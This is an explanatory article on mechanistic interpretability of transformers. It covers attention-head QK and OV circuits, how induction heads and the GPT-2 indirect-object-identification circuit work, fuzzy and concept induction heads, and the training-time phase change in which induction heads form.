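# Induction heads and the indirect-object-identification circuit: how attention-head circuits were found in transformers, and why long reasoning has not been explained the same way

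## Transformers, attention heads and what a circuit is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Engineers choose the architecture and the training method, and training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the procedure the network ends up using, and the weights are hard to read. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover this procedure from the weights.

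Much of this research looks for circuits, small parts of a network's computation that produce one recognisable behaviour. Two became the standard examples for language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, in networks with only two layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The paper called this task indirect object identification. Both circuits explain how a model arrives at a single next token. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and nobody has a comparable account of how they do that.

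### From a sentence to a prediction

The sentence about Mary and John has fourteen tokens (thirteen words and a comma). GPT-2 small has a learned vector for each token, called an embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The computation therefore starts with a sequence of fourteen vectors.

Each of these vectors starts a residual stream, the vector at a token position that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and an MLP layer. The heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and the MLP layer processes each position separately. Each head or MLP layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes a result and adds it back. Because nothing overwrites the stream, information stays there unless a later component adds its negative, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They saw hints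 that some components do this.

Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information from one position to another. At the start, the vector at the final "to" contains only the word "to" and its position, fourteenth. Any information about Mary or John that affects the prediction must reach that position through attention. In a decoder-only transformer, the design that GPT-2 and its successors share, a head can use information from the current position and earlier ones, but not later ones. The stream at "Mary" therefore contains nothing about John, whose name comes two words later.

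After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the final vector into logits, one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software samples a token from them. Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out in full; in short form it is

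$$\text{logits} = W_U\, x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\, h + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} W_U\, m .$$

A researcher can therefore calculate how much any one head adds directly to the logit of "Mary". Because the network rescales the vector just before this step (layer normalisation), the logit divides exactly into separate contributions only if the researcher holds the scale fixed. The direct contribution also leaves out a head's effects through later heads, which account for much of what both standard circuits do.

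What follows covers MLP layers in much less detail than attention heads, partly for convenience. Elhage and colleagues studied models without MLP layers and acknowledged that they had made far less progress in understanding those layers.

### Inside one attention head

The head receives the residual stream at position $i$ as a vector $x_i$, which may be hundreds or tens of thousands of numbers long. Three of the head's four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, compress $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value of length $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128. The fourth, $W_O$, expands the result back to full length.

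The head first computes a score for each pair made up of the current position $i$ and a position $j$ no later than $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} .$$

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and the head uses them to average the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j .$$

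Suppose a head at the final "to" gives "Mary" a score of 2, each "John" a score of 0, and everything else a score too low to matter. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, "Mary" gets a weight of about 0.79 and each "John" about 0.11. The head's output is then mostly a transformed copy of the stream above "Mary". If that copy points in the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", the head has in effect copied the name to the end of the sentence.

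The four matrices act only in pairs. The score depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ through the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and the output depends on the other two through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit of the head. "Circuit" here means half of a single head, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of this subject. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends there. For a head in the first layer, multiplying in the embedding and unembedding matrices gives two tables over the vocabulary, each with about 2.5 billion entries. One table gives the score between any two tokens, and the other gives the effect of attending to a token on the logit of every next token.

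Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify studying the halves separately. Suppose we run a model made only of attention heads, record every attention weight, and run it again with the weights frozen at those values. The logits are now a linear function of the input tokens, so all the non-linearity was in the choice of where to attend. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes the same division in terms of axes. The attention weights mix positions and change with every text, while $W_{OV}$ acts on the content at each position and stays fixed after training.

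This separation causes some of the mistakes that small models make. In a one-layer model, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" by attending from "in" or "at" back to "keep". Its output then depends only on "keep", so it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights.

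### How heads combine

A head in the first layer can use only tokens and their positions. A model with a single layer of attention can learn many rules such as "keep" earlier in the text and "in" as the current token making "mind" more likely to come next, but not much else. From the second layer on, a head can also use what earlier heads wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, according to the matrix through which the later head reads the earlier head's output.

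The scores show how two of them arise. Split the stream into the part $u$ that some earlier head wrote and the remainder $r$, so that $x_i = r_i + u_i$. Leaving aside the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the later head's score becomes

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j + r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j + u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_j .$$

The term with $u_j$ alone is K-composition: the earlier head has changed the key at the position under consideration. An early head might, for example, have marked "went" as the word that comes after "John", and a later head can then find "went" by that mark. The term with $u_i$ alone is Q-composition, where the earlier head has changed the query at the current position. If something has written at the final "to" that John is a repeated name, a later head's query there can score both Johns lower. (In the last term the earlier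 head contributes on both sides.)

V-composition changes the information a later head moves without changing its attention scores. One head brings information to the second "John", and a later head, attending from the final "to" to that "John", moves it to the end of the sentence. The two OV matrices multiply, so the pair behaves like one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops. Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads matter little in small two-layer models, where the gain in power came from Q- and K-composition. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small uses all three kinds of composition.

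Each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream, perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of its dimensions. Two heads in successive layers can easily use parts that don't overlap, in which case they don't interact, so researchers have to measure which heads compose with which.

### Two senses of in-context learning

People often cite induction heads as the explanation of in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text in the prompt to better predict later text, with no change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of "in-context learning".

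The better-known meaning, which the work on GPT-3 made famous, is few-shot learning. For example, a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, and the model translates it.

In-context learning also has a broader meaning, which is that language models predict tokens later in a document better than earlier ones because they have more context to go on. The usual measure of prediction is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it falls as the context grows. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning as the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, averaged over many texts, so a more negative number means more learning. They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

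They work mainly with falling loss because it does not depend on which tasks a researcher chooses. They acknowledge that this measure does not isolate any particular ability. Loss later in a text falls when the model identifies the language as Portuguese, for example, or retrieves a character's surname from an earlier passage. Showing that a head accounts for much of the fall in loss therefore does not yet show that it accounts for few-shot translation, although the two tend to go together on average.

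### Circuits as subgraphs

Since every component adds to the same stream, any component can in principle affect any later one, however many layers separate them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the model as a graph, with components as nodes and possible flows of information as edges. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can connect through queries, keys or values. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

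A circuit's nodes can also be features, which are directions in a network's activations that stand for recognisable properties of the input. Chris Olah and colleagues used features as nodes when they introduced the idea of a circuit for image-recognition networks in the 2020 essay *Zoom In*. Wang and colleagues call their own definition coarser, and it is, because one head may do several unrelated jobs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows both heads and features as nodes. It also distinguishes explaining a model's performance across a set of similar prompts, as with Wang and colleagues' sentences, from explaining its output on one particular prompt.

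"Responsible for" is a causal claim, and the basic test is ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average and see what changes.

A circuit belongs to a particular trained model, and different models can solve the same task in quite different ways. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, with six names and a rigid template. A model with one head could only split its probability about evenly between the two names in the prompt. A model with two heads in a single layer, and therefore no composition, got every case right. The toy task is much easier than English, but the result suggests that GPT-2 small's 26-head circuit is not the only way to solve this problem.

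### One forward pass or many

Everything described so far happens in one forward pass. The text enters at the bottom, the streams run up through the layers, and logits for the next token come out at the top. To generate another token, the software appends the sampled token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model repeats this loop to write a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its answer, so a thousand tokens of reasoning take a thousand passes.

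Within a forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result from the top layer cannot reach the bottom layer at any position. It can return to the bottom only as a token, which reduces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to one choice from the vocabulary. Later positions can attend to intermediate results at earlier positions, but only from layers above the one that produced them, and the tokens so far already determine all of those results. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits identify the computation behind one specific token, and that behaviour unfolding over many generated tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise.

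Both standard examples stay within a single forward pass, and they overlap. Wang and colleagues drew the names at random, so nothing learned in training could make Mary a likelier answer than John, and the model has to find the answer in the prompt, as it does in induction. Their circuit also contains induction heads, in a role nobody had predicted. An induction head at the second "John" would ordinarily raise the logit of "went", the word after the first "John", which is the wrong answer here. In this circuit, later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John" and as a sign that the name is a repeat. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce that signal.

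## How an induction head works

An induction head raises the logit of token B when the current token is A and B followed A earlier in the text. Researchers write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Names are a typical case. Olsson and colleagues use the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* as an example, in which "The Dursleys" is split into four tokens. Once the name has occurred, a model that reaches its first tokens again can copy the rest. The rule is the same whatever A and B are, so it also works for a name that never occurred in training.

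### Expanding a two-layer model into paths

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by rewriting small models algebraically. These attention-only models had at most two layers and typically twelve heads per layer. Leaving aside layer normalisation, such a model is a product with one factor for the embedding, one for each layer and one for the unembedding. Each layer's factor is a sum, because the layer leaves the stream as it was and adds the output of every head. Multiplying everything out gives one term for every path from an input token to the logits. For two layers the result is

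$$\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^{h}\otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E \;+\; \sum_{h_1,\,h_2} A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E .$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and $A^h$ is the table of attention weights for head $h$. In each term, the part left of $\otimes$ describes how information moves between positions, and the part right of it describes what happens to the content. The identity, $\mathrm{Id}$, means that no information moves between positions.

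The first term is the direct path from a token to the prediction of the next one. It can only represent which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With twelve heads per layer, the first sum has 24 paths through a single head, and the second has 144 paths through one head in each layer, which are the virtual heads of V-composition.

To find out which paths mattered, Elhage and colleagues ran the model several times with its attention weights frozen. In the first run they kept every head's output out of the residual stream, so that only the direct path reached the logits. In the next run they added the output each head had computed in the first, which included the paths through one head but not those through two. The fall in loss from one run to the next measured how much each group of paths contributed. The 144 virtual heads together contributed little, and among the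 single heads, those in the second layer were the most worth studying.

Fixing the attention weights leaves open why a second-layer head attends where it does. Elhage and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly each second-layer head $h_2$ reads what each first-layer head $h_1$ writes. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

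where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the later head reads from directions in which the earlier one doesn't write, the product is small. They subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give.

Most pairs of heads barely interacted, but one first-layer head had strong K-composition with several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. The first-layer head attends mainly to the token before the current one and is now called a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind this comparison. The corrected version still shows the link with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition than they first reported, with two of the induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

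### From A to B in two steps

Take the text "A B C A". The model has to predict what follows the second A, and the pattern suggests B.

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At B, it attends to A and writes a transformed copy of A into the stream. The stream at B then encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A, in different directions. Likewise, the stream at C encodes that B came before it, and the stream at the second A encodes that C came before it.

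In the second layer, the induction head at the final A computes its query from that token. Its key matrix reads from the directions in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position describes the preceding token. The query for A therefore matches the key at B, and the head attends to B. Its value matrix reads the token at that position, B itself, and the OV circuit turns this into a higher logit for B.

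Written out, the part of the score that matters is

$$s_{ij} \approx t_i^{\top}\, W\, t_{j-1}, \qquad W = W_E^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E ,$$

where $t_i$ is the current token and $t_{j-1}$ is the token before the position under consideration. $W$ is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. If its entries are large where the two tokens are the same and small elsewhere, the head does induction.

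Suppose an entry of $W$ is 5 when the tokens match and 0 when they don't. The scores and attention weights at the final A are then as follows.

| Position | Token | Preceding token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on B is $e^5/(e^5+3)$, or about 0.98. Suppose also that full attention to a token adds 4 to that token's logit. B's logit then rises by 3.92, while those of A and C rise by about 0.05 and 0.03. If these were the only three tokens in the vocabulary and nothing else contributed to their logits, the model would give B a probability of about 0.96.

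If we replace the first A with D, no key matches, all four scores are 0, and the toy head spreads its attention evenly. When the current token has not occurred earlier, real induction heads instead attend to the first token of the text (a special start token in Elhage and colleagues' models) and contribute almost nothing. A head's value vector at that token is usually small, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector when they plot where a head attends.

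The toy case also shows that attention weights can be misleading. The first A determines where the head attends, yet it receives less than one percent of the head's attention. Some attribution methods instead estimate a token's importance from the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in input. Elhage and colleagues point out that these methods can fail here too, because a softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one token barely changes when the scores change slightly. In the example, the weight on B changes by only about $0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.02$ per unit of score, although removing the match would cut that weight to 0.25.

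### Why one layer is not enough

Induction predicts B after "A B C A" and C after "A C B A". A head in a one-layer model computes its score from the current token, the token at the other position, and the two positions. The tokens' content contributes the same amount to B's score in both texts, and likewise for C, so the head can't use content to distinguish the two cases.

A head that always attends two tokens back would get both texts right, but only by luck. It would fail on "A B C D A", where B is three tokens back. For induction in general, the score at a position has to depend on the token before it, and in a single layer nothing has moved that information there.

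One-layer models have a weaker substitute for induction heads. In one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models, ten of the twelve heads were copying heads by the measure described below. A copying head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's logit. Which tokens count as plausible depends on a table of token pairs fixed during training, regardless of what preceded the earlier token in the text. A few of these heads come close to induction when a word is tokenized differently with and without a space before it. For example, "Ralph" may be one token after a space but "R" and "alph" without one. Some heads attend from "R" back to the whole word and predict "alph".

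An induction head doesn't rely on a table of plausible token pairs, so it should work even on random text. To test this, Elhage and colleagues sampled tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, making a sequence unlike anything in the training data, and repeated it three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had come next in the earlier copies, which knowledge of ordinary word order can't explain.

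### Evidence in the weights

Elhage and colleagues also checked the mechanism without running the model on any text. In their notation, K-composition with a previous-token head adds a term

$$\mathrm{Id}\otimes A^{h_{\text{prev}}}\otimes W$$

to the induction head's QK circuit. The three parts describe the query side, the key side and the comparison. $\mathrm{Id}$ says that the query comes from the current token itself. $A^{h_{\text{prev}}}$ says that the previous-token head has moved the information in the key forward by one position. $W$ is the table from the toy case, which should favour pairs of identical tokens. The OV circuit needs a similar property, since attending to a token should raise that token's own logit.

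Both tables are too large to read entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarise them with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted mixture of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to this mixture raises the logits of the same mixture. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones. A matrix that copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and so should a $W$ that matches identical tokens.

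When Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the QK and OV circuits, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both are positive. This result isn't circular, a concern they considered because they had first selected these heads for their strong K-composition. That measure gives only the size of the interaction, so a large $W$ could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and they didn't use the OV circuit to select the heads.

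Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first diagonal entry is negative. In a vocabulary of two tokens, attending to the first would lower its own logit. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so positive ones guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues say as much, and report that other measures and their own inspection of the weights gave the same picture.

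Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how much of the heads' usefulness this simple account captures in other two-layer attention-only models, and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised rule and compared the resulting increase in loss with the increase from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the difference in loss. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered another 10%. The two rules therefore miss about a quarter of what the induction head's attention contributes, even in models this small.

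Matching two tokens helps when A has occurred several times with different successors, because the token before A can help choose between them. The correction to Elhage and colleagues' diagram also suggests that longer matches are possible, since an induction head that also reads from a head attending to the last several tokens has the information to match a longer sequence.

### A variant in GPT-2

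Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which a head copies a position instead of a token. Heads can do this because GPT-2's residual stream contains position vectors.

In "A B C A", an earlier head at the final A attends to the first A and copies its position, 1, into the residual stream at the final A. The induction head uses this to compute its query, shifting the position forward by one. The query then matches the key at position 2, which contains that position's own vector, so the head attends to B. The OV circuit copies B as before. This is Q-composition because the earlier head has changed the query. The keys need no information about preceding tokens.

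A weight matrix can easily perform the shift if the position vectors consist of sines and cosines of different frequencies. Moving one position along then rotates each sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, which a matrix can do. Elhage and colleagues use the same fact to explain how a previous-token head can attend one position back.

The variant still needs two layers, because one head has to find the earlier A before another can use its position. It isn't available in models that never add position to the stream. Elhage and colleagues' models use position only when they compute queries and keys, as do models with the popular rotary method of encoding position.

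### Scoring heads in larger models

The mechanism is much harder to read from the weights in models with many layers and with MLP layers, because the MLP layers can transform the information passed between heads. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by what it does on repeated sequences of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

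The prefix-matching score is measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times after a start token. It is the average attention from each token to the positions just after its earlier occurrences. The copying score also uses 25 random tokens, but the head's output is converted directly into logits, without passing through later layers. The score is the share of the total increase in logits that goes to the attended token. It is rescaled so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens' logits and 1 means it raises only the attended token's. Both scores are averaged over ten such sequences.

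In small attention-only models, the two scores agree well with the eigenvalue measures. In larger models, a high score shows that a head behaves like an induction head, but not which mechanism it uses, since a head that uses GPT-2's variant could score as high as one that uses K-composition. Both scores vary continuously, so the cutoff for calling a head an induction head is partly a matter of choice. Some heads in models with more than 16 layers meet only half the definition, because they score well on prefix matching but have a negative copying score.

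The scores take so little compute that researchers can calculate them at many points in training, and they show that induction heads appear quite suddenly. They also show that the heads form in the last layer of small attention-only models, while in models with 24 or 40 layers most are in the first half. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the same definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward.

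### Matching on meaning

Olsson and colleagues suggest that some induction heads go beyond literal repetition and follow a looser rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. They looked for examples in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and describe three heads that also pass the test on random tokens.

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
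| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head is in layer 7. Given the same passage in English, French and German, it attends from a word in one language to the translation of the next word in an earlier version. Its attention moves through the earlier version in roughly the same order as the current text, except where the word order or the number of tokens differs. It doesn't always raise the logit of the right translation directly, which fits its low copying score. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

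The researchers wrote an artificial text to test the pattern-matching head. Each line has two words, such as a month and an animal or a colour and a fruit, followed by a colon and a number that stands for that combination of categories. To predict the number, a model has to find an earlier line with the same combination. At the colon after "January bird", the head attends mainly to the line "April fish", even though "grey bird" shares a word with "January bird" and "April fish" does not. On a range of similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on correct positions.

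Olsson and colleagues offer these few selected heads as evidence that induction heads can do more than literal copying. They could not work out the mechanism in a model of this size, but they propose two explanations for why the same head copies random tokens and also matches meanings. The head may carry out a general procedure that includes literal copying as a special case, just as translation could include translating English into English. Or it may copy literally when it uses token embeddings directly, and do something more abstract when it uses the output of earlier layers. If those layers give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, the same comparison will match the two words.

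In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for studying attention heads and use it to examine an induction head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. They score heads by literal induction on ordinary text instead of random tokens. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely.

One of the middle-layer heads matches rhymes. In a poem, it attends from the last token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query and one at the key. The pair that contributes most consists of a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the key encodes what came just before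 the attended position, but here it encodes a sound rather than a particular token.

The OV circuit of this head works exactly as it does in literal induction. Its leading pair of features links "the current token is a line break" to "predict a line break". The head is loose only in where it attends. The translation head seems to be loose in its output too, since its low copying score suggests that it doesn't copy tokens literally. "Fuzzy induction" therefore covers at least two kinds of head, those that are loose only in where they attend and those that are also loose in what they output, and the prefix-matching score can't distinguish them.

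Luger and colleagues also found heads that match antonyms, words in different languages, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same place in two lists. A score that counts only literal matches will understate what these heads do. Their other examples show that a head picked for one task may also do others. A head known from earlier work for tracking line width also joined the two halves of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Similarly, the 65% result shows that the pattern-matching head can sort months from colours when the text requires it, but is little evidence of what the head does in most texts.

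### Copying tokens and copying words

Translation is awkward for a head that copies one token at a time, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. For example, "potatoes" is two tokens, but the French "pommes de terre" is four. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have separate heads for copying tokens and for copying whole words, which they call concept induction heads. They looked for both kinds in four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each.

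Feucht and colleagues tested for concept heads using words and names of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt has random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens and "w". A second prompt has a different first half, so it offers nothing to copy. The researchers took a head's output at the last random token in the first prompt and put it in the same place in the second, a technique called activation patching, then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w". The token after the patched position is "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely must carry information about more than the next token. To score token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the very next one.

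The two scores identified largely different heads and did not correlate. Feucht and colleagues also tested whether the concept heads might copy any sequence of several tokens. When random tokens replaced the word, the largest effect on the second token was at most a third as large, which suggests the heads copy meaningful units.

Token heads and concept heads also attend to different places. Suppose "the windowpane" has already appeared, with "windowpane" split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", and the current token is again "the". Token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Concept heads attend to "ane", the last token of the word, where earlier research found that models tend to store the whole word's meaning. The division isn't perfect, since in Llama-2-7b, one of the four models, the head with the third-highest token score also attends noticeably to the ends of words.

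Ablation separated the two routes more clearly. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words, each followed by a second list to complete, and replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages over other text. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. Ablating token heads eliminated the copying of nonsense tokens and left the other tasks largely intact. Copying of English words survived either ablation, as expected if either route is enough to copy them. The results were less clear for Pythia-6.9b, which had the least training data of the four models. The separation was also weaker when all the words were single tokens, so token heads may help with meaning in that case.

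With 32 token heads ablated, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. When asked to repeat a short Python loop that builds a list, Llama-3-8b produced an equivalent one-line expression instead. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain injury. One patient read "canary" as "parrot" because he or she could no longer convert letters to sounds but still had some access to meaning.

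Feucht and colleagues also tested whether concept heads carry a meaning or a word in a particular language. They took the outputs of the 80 highest-scoring concept heads in Llama-2-7b while it translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and patched them into a run in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads, which carry information about the task, instead changed the output language and kept the original concept. The two groups of heads overlap somewhat, and in each of the two Llama models, the same head ranks first in both groups.

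The studies differ on where in a model the looser matching happens. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mostly in the early to middle layers and token heads more often in late ones. This matches Olsson and colleagues' examples, where the translation head is in layer 7 and the literal copying head is in layer 21. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the order was roughly reversed. The studies used different scores as well as different models, so it is hard to say whether the order really differs between models.

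The mechanism of concept heads is also less well understood than that of the original induction heads. Feucht and colleagues identified concept heads by their effects and by where they attend, but did not trace how their keys arise. A previous-token head would not be enough, because in the windowpane example it would record at "ane" only that "p" came before, but the concept head has to match "the", three tokens back. Either an earlier part of the model carries that information to the end of the word, or the concept head finds its target in another way.

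## How induction heads form during training

Induction heads appear suddenly and early in training. Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of 34 transformers during training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and scored the heads in each snapshot. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the larger models, this is one or two percent of the way through.

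### The phase change

In-context learning improved sharply in the same window. Before it, loss at token 500 was less than 0.15 nats lower than at token 50. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.) Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats lower, and the gap stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means the models gave the right token about 1.5 times ($e^{0.4}$) as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, as a geometric mean. Olsson and colleagues call this transition a phase change, like ice melting. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never went through it.

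The phase change also appears as a bump in the training loss curve, the only one in the curve. Loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but during the phase change it briefly falls faster again. The curve averages over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would have too small an effect to see.

Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", but it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies the token that followed the previous occurrence would make this error, so the example is more specific evidence of induction than the overall fall in loss, though it comes from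 only one paragraph.

Oddly, the gap of about 0.4 nats is nearly the same in a two-layer model and in the model with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The mechanism could also change later in training while the gap stays constant. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge this, and consider their case stronger for the phase change than for the finished model.

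They also checked for outside causes. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and small models trained only on books went through the same transition. But they trained each model only once, and all models with the same dataset saw the same text in the same order. For the largest models they had only 14 or 15 snapshots, each taken after twice as many training steps as the last, so they could only roughly show that the changes happened at the same time. Other heads that depend on composition could also form in this window and account for part of the improvement.

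### Smeared keys

If induction heads cause the improvement, making them easier to form should bring it forward. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head uses a key that mixes a token's ordinary key with the ordinary key of the token before it. The head learns its own $\alpha$ during training, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, which is the weight on the current token's key. In the text "A B C A", if $\sigma(\alpha) = 0.3$, the key at B is 30% B's ordinary key and 70% A's. A head at the final A can then find B without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction.

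The hypothesis predicts that one-layer models with smeared keys will go through the phase change and that deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they do without smeared keys.

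The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than matching curves because the researchers changed the architecture and the improvement shifted with it. However, smeared keys help any head whose target depends on the preceding token, not only induction heads. The smeared-key models in the paper have only one or two layers, and Olsson and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions about large models from them.

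### Why the change is abrupt

A previous-token head does little to reduce loss until a later head uses its output, and the later head can't find its target until the previous-token head works. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate the effect with a toy model in which the output is a product of separately learned parts. With single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and a target of 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$, and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

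$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc .$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of about 0.0001, and the loss hardly moves. As each one grows, the others grow faster, and the loss eventually drops steeply. If we instead fix $b$ and $c$ at 1, $a$ grows at a rate of $1-a$, and the loss falls smoothly with no plateau.

To look for such parts in a real network, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give that character's label. They reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, when the networks could only guess between the two labels in the sequence, and then rose quickly to nearly 100%.

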